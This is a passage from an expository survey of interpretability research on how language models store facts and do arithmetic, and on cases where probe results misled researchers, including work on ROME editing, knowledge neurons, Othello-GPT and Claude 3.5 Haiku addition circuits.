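where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The new matrix gives exactly v* for k*. If we ignore C, any other key k receives a share (k*·k)/(k*·k*) of the change. With k* = (2, 1), for example, the key (1, 1) receives 60% of it and the key (1, −2) none, so the edit mostly affects subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in all test cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, much as tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts.

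Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing also agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should succeed more often at a layer where that fact has a strong trace. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

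| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when they matched the task to tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, tracing added only about 3 points.

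Edits can succeed in the wrong place because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A changed layer can add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh the evidence for "Seattle" from elsewhere in the model. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it supplied the original one. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where best to edit it.

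An edited fact may also behave differently from an original one. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME on layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, "South" became the leading candidate for the next word at about layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" led from layer 24. This one case suggests that the edit added a shortcut instead of replacing an entry in the original memory.

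### Rephrasing the prompt

The traced layer can change even when the fact stays the same. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL several prompts that link a landmark to its city, and recorded the layer with the strongest trace:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
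| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

A shift of four layers may mean little if the method restores a band of layers at once, but a shift of eight is harder to dismiss. The prompts also differ in more than style. "The most iconic structure in" could lead to "France" or "Europe", so the model may have to do different work to reach "Paris". Benz and colleagues describe their observations as exploratory, and the results for each fact tended to fall in the same region of the network. A trace may therefore identify a region reasonably well, but these examples give little reason to trust it to identify a single layer.

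In both Space Needle prompts in the table, "Seattle" was among the top ten candidates at layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer. Benz and colleagues think the word "downtown" caused this. When they moved that word to the start of the prompt, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, but the trace still peaked at layer 14. So an answer can become readable early because of a nearby word, without the model retrieving the fact.

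### Neurons that seem to hold facts

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed that particular MLP neurons express particular facts. It searched for these neurons with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is \_\_", using a method called integrated gradients. This method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the right answer by raising the neuron's activation from zero in small steps and adding up the effects.

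This idea has had mixed results. Meng and colleagues tried editing facts in GPT-2 XL through such neurons, and the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in only 28.7% of cases, against 22.2% with no edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that the same editing methods can change how a model handles certain points of grammar, and calls the thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

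In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small and picked the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each made the list for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If neurons stored separate facts, the lists should have differed between prompts with answers like "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered it. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and that removing them makes an answer already in the residual stream more likely. This fits McGrath and colleagues' earlier finding that late MLPs often lower the score of the most likely word. A method that selects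 neurons by their influence will pick out such neurons whether they raise or lower the answer's probability.

Balogh's result is strong evidence against reading integrated gradients as a map of stored facts in that layer, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the network. According to the standard account, most retrieval happens in early and middle MLPs, so one would least expect to find it in the last layer. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in the original study store facts. That study used a different kind of model, called BERT.

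### Cells for entities

There is better evidence for neurons that respond to a particular person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call these entity cells. They looked for them in seven models, using 200 well-known entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron they measured z, its activation at the end of the name relative to its usual level on general prompts, and calculated

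stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean of 6 scores 36 if its standard deviation is 1, but only 9 if its standard deviation is 4. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied each cell's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 when they altered the Obama cell, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this type. This test is harsher than removing the cell, because a factor of 0 removes its output, whereas −3 writes three times that output in the opposite direction. The damage shows that this direction matters for Obama, but the model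 might still have recalled the facts if the cell had only been removed.

Their second experiment addresses this by adding information instead. They replaced the entity's name with X in questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at X to an average over many entities, and turned on one entity's cells. They counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer by this standard with the name present, turning on the right cells succeeded 63.3% of the time. Turning on another entity's cell succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did using the average alone. For most of the entities where the right cells worked, a single cell was enough. Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity, up to 200 times the cell's normal departure from the average, so 63.3% is probably optimistic,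 though it is still far above the controls.

The cells also respond to more than one form of a name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell as the correct spelling. Versions of "Paris" in several languages also shared a cell, as did "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The effects were weaker in the other models, except for a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had nearly the same cells.

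Turning on Obama's entity cell gives the model access to his spouse, party and birthplace, so the cell does not hold a single fact. It seems to belong to the first stage of recall, where the model identifies the subject. Finding a cell for Lyon would show how the model recognizes the city, but not whether it reaches Paris through France or by a direct link, since both routes could start from that cell.

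### Several routes to one fact

A model may be able to retrieve the same fact by several routes. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) discusses "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate sets of neurons that all appear to store the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy among whole layers. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

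They first used activation locking to find when the model finishes processing the name. This method copies the activation at "Angela Merkel" after one layer into all the layers above it, so that no later layer can develop it further. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer where the activation can be locked and the model still answers "German".

Next they searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be dropped without losing the answer. In their illustration, locking works from layer 9, and the search goes as follows:

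1. They feed the starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 5. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. The model answers "English", so this jump skips too much.
2. They try layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
3. They feed layer 4's output into the highest later layer that preserves the answer, which is layer 8, and continue until locking the result gives "German".

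Finally, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified. This often produced a second path that also led to the right answer. The table gives averages, with the starting vectors counted as one step:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer at which locking keeps the answer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
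| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The first paths nearly always contain several layers, so a model doesn't usually retrieve a fact in one step. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the first paths skip no layers. For about a third of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other, and the model still gave the right answer.

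They offer this as an explanation of Hase's result. If a fact needs several transformations in a row, an edit can work by changing any one of them, regardless of where the model stores the information. The explanation is plausible, and the second paths would also help explain why so many layers can supply a fact. But Hochman and colleagues did not edit any facts, so they have not tested it.

It is also unclear whether models use the second paths in normal operation. The search gives layers inputs they would never normally receive, and the details of the method affect the outcome. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest activation on the path instead of activations from the Bill Gates prompt, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, while the first paths hardly changed. But the search tries only a few of the possible combinations,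 so it may have missed some paths.

The first paths matter more for telling recall from computation. They confirm that even a plain look-up takes several layers, so finding that an answer took many necessary steps inside the network is not evidence that the model computed it.

### From a fact's location to an answer's source

In most localization studies, researchers select prompts that the model completes correctly and assume it recalled the answers. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) question that assumption. A model may say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it stored that fact or because her name sounds Swedish. The researchers judged that the model probably relied on such clues for 510 of the 1,209 prompts in a standard test set for GPT-2 XL. In another count, 365 of the prompts had subjects too obscure for the model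 to have memorized the fact.

They built cleaner sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using made-up names to find answers that rested on clues alone. In causal tracing, middle MLPs were important when the model recalled an exact fact, while late MLPs at the prompt's last token were important for guesses and answers based on clues. Location can help separate remembered facts from lucky guesses, at least on average. But the middle MLPs were also important when the model continued ordinary text that didn't call for a fact, so their importance is not specific to factual recall.

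In the Lyon question, neither a strong trace at the city's token nor a swap of the whole activation there can show whether the model retrieved France or Paris. Editing the model to place Lyon in Japan would be more informative, but still ambiguous. If the model kept answering "Paris", it might link Lyon directly to Paris, or the edit might have missed another route to France.

Knowing where a fact is stored is even weaker evidence about whether written reasoning was post-hoc rationalization. If researchers found a stored link from Lyon to Paris, they would know that the model could answer without reasoning, but not that it had done so on a particular occasion. A model that writes "Lyon is in France, and the capital of France is Paris" also has to recall both facts, so we would expect signs of recall even when the reasoning does lead to the answer. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large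 Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the activity of knowledge neurons to judge whether a model has recalled the facts it needs for reasoning. This assumes that the same neurons express a fact in every context. Even if they do, their activity shows at most that the model retrieved a fact while it was writing. To find out whether the answer depended on the written steps, an experimenter has to change those steps, or the activations over them, and see whether the answer changes.

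## How arithmetic mixes stored results with calculation

Merullo and colleagues sharply lowered arithmetic accuracy by editing a model's weights, but this could not show whether a model stores its sums or calculates them. Researchers who have traced individual sums through a network find that a model can do both within one answer.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure, such as column addition, or recall memorized answers. They gave Llama 3 8B and three other models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept those the models answered correctly. Llama 3 8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce 158 in one forward pass. It could conceivably use a table of memorized answers, because only about half a million additions have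 a result of 1,000 or less.

Activation patching was used to find the circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that does the arithmetic. It replaced the activations of each attention head and MLP with those from other problems, such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers raise the score of the right answer. With all other parts set to their average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs had to keep their own activations.

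Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder (the first number is even, say), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. Each rule allows many answers, but a few rules together can single one out. Here is an invented set for 226 − 68:

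| Rule | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 |
| The result is even | 16 |
| The result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 158 |

In a real model, each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers rather than ruling any out, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

If this account is right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly damage the problems that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues set each rule's neurons to zero in turn. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on problems that the rule didn't cover. They also found that removing neurons from all the rules that covered a problem did far more damage than removing the same number from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this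 way brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions from early in training.

The model's own mistakes were harder to explain. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, however, those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a "bag" of memorized rules rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table. The word "memorized" is debatable. About 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responds to all of them isn't a store of separate answers. The neuron or the layers before it must do a rough subtraction, and the study doesn't explain how.

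### Clocks and digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation based on how models represent numbers. In three models of similar size, two of them also in the earlier study, they found that a number's activation is close to a combination of a straight line and several circles. On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, as hours do on a clock. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles:

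| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle alone would be enough to distinguish the numbers if the activations were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help to separate them.

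To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in an idealized version of the first number's activation, built only from the line and the circles. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a curve without circles. They could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one, and they acknowledge that a model may also add in other ways.

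The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to every tenth result follows a remainder rule in one and is part of a clock in the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. At least for addition in this model, the rules therefore look more like parts of a single calculation than the word "bag" suggests.

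Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition mechanism for questions such as "What month is six months after August?". It adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it could easily have stored the answers to all 144 combinations of a month and an offset up to twelve. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. They found the directions to move with DAS, which can itself create effects, but they trained it on each task separately, so the training never rewarded answering a month question with 14.

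Llama 3.1 8B fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but it often adds correctly and then doesn't convert the sum into a month correctly. The transfer produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of these failures.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) instead divide the work by digit. They identified separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds. They then ran 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573. Swaps of this kind produced the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When the replacement activations for the units came from a sum with a carry, the tens digit usually stayed the same, so the model seems to handle carries outside the units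 group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the rules in the "bag" are pieces of these digit groups. However, the groups together contain about 60% of the neurons in the layers studied, so they locate the calculation much less precisely than the 28 neurons do.

The rules also carry over to other problem formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that each of three Llama models uses a shared core of arithmetic neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When the largest model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues attribute the failures to the state of a shared circuit rather than to separate circuits. But both runs have the same right answer, and the copied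 activations come from layers where that answer is already forming, so the repair may just deliver the answer without showing what went wrong.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the clearest picture of stored results inside a calculation. The researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". To make such a graph, they train a replacement for the model's MLPs that approximates their outputs using a large set of features, few of which are active on any one prompt. The graph shows which active features strengthen which others as the model produces its answer.

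For 36 + 59 the graph contains two paths that run in parallel:

1. The rough path starts from features for numbers of about the right size. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
2. The exact path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

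One path gives a sum near 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. The researchers call the 6-and-9 feature a "lookup table" feature because the model has memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they made a graph for the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the carrying procedure. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. It learned to describe addition from explanations people write, while training shaped the addition circuit directly, without requiring the model to be able to describe it.

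A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the method is valid and the answer is right. The description here is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. The model also gave this description after answering. If it had written out the column addition first, it might have used those steps.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active when there is no plus sign nearby. One example is a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, and adding the 6 from the volume number gives a last digit of 5. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the answer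 changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model evidently used a stored single-digit sum to work out the year rather than recalling a memorized date.

A model can also use a stored sum in a later step of a calculation. For the input "(4 + 5) * 3", the model's features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output "9". Because the expression continues, they also activate features that use the 9 to get 27.

According to the companion paper on the method, an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the real one, and covers only part of the calculation. The graph also doesn't explain the model's attention, which the method treats as given. So the researchers treat graphs as hypotheses to test on the real model, as they did with the citation.

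### Planting false answers

In these studies, researchers had to infer from the activations what a model had stored. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by planting false answers. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a random wrong sum, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a false sum differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum. If the network later answers 7143 to this problem, it must have memorized that answer.

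They did the same with two-hop questions about invented people. If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the true answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen, and Drew is the intermediate value. In a small share of the 6,400 training questions, the answer given was someone else.

At first, the addition network gave the true sums even for problems whose training labels were false. It began to memorize the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and was still nearly perfect on new sums.

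Du and colleagues then checked whether the network still worked towards the true sum on the problems it had memorized. They converted its activations into output early, as Geva and colleagues had done for facts, and looked at the first digit of the answer:

| | True first digit | Memorized first digit |
|---|---|---|
| After the next-to-last layer | About 50% | About 10% |
| After the last layer | About 0% | About 100% |

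So the network begins to calculate and then overrides the result, though it may not complete the true sum. Adding only the first digits of the two numbers and ignoring any carry would also be right about half the time. In the two-hop network, a linear probe found the true person in just over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing.

The memorized answers also depended on the calculation. Du and colleagues removed the directions that encode the intermediate person, Drew, until a probe could identify that person less than 10% of the time. This made the false answers considerably less likely, which we wouldn't expect if the network linked the question directly to the false answer. The removal harmed true answers on new questions even more.

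The circuit for new questions lay mostly inside the circuit for memorized answers. Some overlap is inevitable because both circuits have to read the same names and write a name in the same place, so the removal of Drew is stronger evidence that memorization builds on the calculation.

In the addition network, memorizing a false sum required only small changes to existing neurons. One neuron responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The true sum of 3536 + 4028 is 7564, which is in that range, but the training data gave it as 6108. After the network memorized the false sum, the neuron's activation on that problem was 0.18 instead of 2.07, but its overall pattern hardly changed. Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic", a rule with an exception for one problem. Restoring the activations from before memorization sharply weakened the false answers and had little effect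 on new sums.

These small networks learned to calculate before they memorized. A larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture also formed true sums in its early layers and overwrote them later. But the network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* memorized its training questions before it learned to combine facts. When memorization comes first, there may be no calculation for memorization to build on.

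### Asking about each step

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both recall and computation to add 36 + 59. It retrieves the last digit of 6 + 9, but it also has to pick out those digits from the two longer numbers and combine the result with an estimate of the sum's size. This combination can work for pairs of numbers the model has never seen together. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together determine the answer. We therefore have to ask whether each step is recalled or computed, rather than the answer as a whole. For the month questions, checking each step also shows where the error occurs, since the sum is often right when the month is wrong.

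The planted answers show why evidence about one step doesn't establish how the network performs the next. The two-hop network used Drew as an intermediate step in producing an answer that it had certainly memorized. An experimenter who removed Drew and saw the network stop giving the right answer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had computed it.

Du and colleagues did not run a swap like Merin's, which would be a better test. If the network computes the last step, replacing Drew with another mentor should change the answer to that mentor's crush. There would be no reason to expect that change if the network had memorized the false answer.

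## Cases in which probe results misled researchers

An ablation can suggest the wrong conclusion, as it did in the two-hop network with planted answers, and a probe can do so just as easily. In each case below, a probe result supported one account of what happens inside a network, and a further test changed or weakened that account. In some cases the researchers who trained the probe also ran the further test, so they weren't misled, but the case still shows what they would have concluded without it.

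### A digit in another base

A textbook formula covers the task of Darade and Thorat's transformers, which had to find one digit of a number written in another base. If N is the number, B the base and D the digit's position, counted from 0 at the right, then

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. In base 16, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The formula finds them as follows:

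| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder after division by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Three networks averaged 99.83% on questions whose combination of N and B was absent from their training data. They therefore compute their answers in the sense used here, but this result does not show how.

The probe results suggested that the network follows the textbook steps, since the quantities were easiest to read in the order in which the formula needs them. At the token for D, a linear probe recovered B^D almost perfectly at layer 0 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final digit was easiest to read at layer 9, at the tokens where the network produces its answer. From these results alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that the network computes the quotient at D's token and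 passes it to the output.

Darade and Thorat tested this by patching only the attention route from D's token to the output positions. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions received from D's token with what a donor prompt would have supplied, and left the rest of the run alone. Each donor differed from the original prompt in a single input. In the table, the percentages are the measured averages, but the example donors are invented, for an original prompt with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, whose answer is 15.

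| Donor differs in | Example donor | Donor's answer | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| B | N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| D | N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions took the quotient from D's token, the donor with N = 100 would have supplied 6 instead of 15 and changed the answer to 6, but the answer never changed. The output positions take from that token which digit to find, but nothing about N or B that affects the answer.

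Blocking attention to D's token gave a compatible result. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when attention was blocked from layer 4 upwards, but fell to 35% when it was blocked from layer 1 upwards. The output therefore depends mostly on what attention carries to it in the early layers. A search for a smaller set of attention routes that could still do the task found that N, B and D reach the output mostly by separate routes. The reduced networks kept 93.4% accuracy.

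The quotient is easy to read at a token that doesn't pass it on partly because, as the probes on untrained networks showed, much of the 0.96 came from the architecture and the input encoding. Darade and Thorat also point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Layers that learn to combine N, B and D at the output may therefore produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

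Another possible reason lies in the training data. The experimenters presented N, B and D in all six orders, and in four of them D comes before at least one of the others. A token can't hold a quotient of numbers that the network hasn't read yet, so training on every order favors a method that doesn't rely on a quotient there. A network trained on only one order might have learned to use the quotient.

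The result also leaves open whether the network uses the formula, because the output positions receive all three inputs and could carry out the textbook steps themselves. Darade and Thorat did not analyze that part of the computation.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a row of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on move lists from 20 million random games. They wanted to know whether the network had memorized "surface statistics" about which moves tend to follow which, or kept track of the board.

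Othello-GPT's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%, so the model had not memorized whole games. But it could have learned general statistics about moves that work on new games, so they probed its activations for the state of the board.

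Li and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This result alone could have suggested that Othello-GPT relied on move statistics and did not represent the board. They then trained small neural networks as probes, which reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

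In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels used to probe Othello-GPT. The model predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The researchers therefore labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, whereas their linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

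A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the colour is the product of the two:

| t (player to move) | m (owner of the disc) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Black |
| +1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | +1 | White |
| −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe on m and t computes the score pm + qt + b. The scores of the two black rows add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two white rows, so both black scores can't lie above a cut-off while both white scores lie below it. The probe can find the empty squares but has to guess the colours. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that got all of those right and half of the rest would score about 76%, close to what the linear probes for black and white scored. A small neural network can multiply m by t, and this multiplication was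 probably the nonlinear part.

Nanda and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The network did represent the board, as Li and colleagues had said, and only their conclusion about the form of that representation needed correcting. Evidence that doesn't come from probes also supports the new labels. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, which makes sense if the network separates the two players' moves.

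The edits to the board are better evidence than either probe of whether the network tracks the board or recalls statistics. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had done about as well with more complicated edits made through their nonlinear probe, and their edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Statistics collected from legal games contain nothing about such boards, so the network probably worked out the moves from something like a board.

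The network may not always use the board to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network could do well with a shortcut such as checking which squares are empty and surrounded. In the first few moves, the board and the legal moves sometimes appeared together in the first layer, possibly because the network had memorized the few openings. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99. The network probably uses both the board and shortcuts, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two paths in one sum.

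Later work usually describes a two-step procedure, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes as updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. But the network could update the board with many narrow rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2024 post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", which uses the phrase for Othello that Nikankin and colleagues use for arithmetic. A readable, editable board is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on stored move statistics, but it doesn't show how the network produces the board.

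### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

Kudo and colleagues used two-step sums, such as a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, to find out when a model arrives at its answers. After three worked examples, the model writes out each equation and solves it, finding b first and then the final answer, a. They trained a separate linear probe for every token and layer, and counted a value as derived at the first token where a probe exceeded 90% accuracy.

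Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its chain of thought, the best probe read b with 50.5% accuracy and a with 17.9%. Once the model was writing the chain, both figures rose to about 100%. Eight other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy for b at 29–67% before the chain. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute the answer while they write, rather than while they read the question.

Their patching experiments supported the same conclusion. Replacing activations over the chain of thought changed the final answer, while replacing those over the question had little effect. But the experimenters kept the text of the chain fixed, which repeats everything the model needs. The experiment shows that the model didn't need a value from the question by that stage, but the model could still have had one.

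The weak point in the probe evidence is the 90% threshold. An accuracy of 50.5% for a single digit is well above chance, and even a low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the information, as the experiment with copied digits showed. Merin found the same problem when repeating the study in Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the question, the same kind of probe read the first operand of b (the 2 in 2 + 3) with only 59% accuracy, although a minimal-pair probe read it perfectly. Applying the 90% threshold would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model no longer had this number, which is stated in the question.

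The rule also gives odd results when the model has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. In Kudo and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 77.8% of the time under this condition, but no probe reached 90% accuracy for either value at any token. Taken literally, the rule implies that the model never derived its answers, even though most of them were correct.

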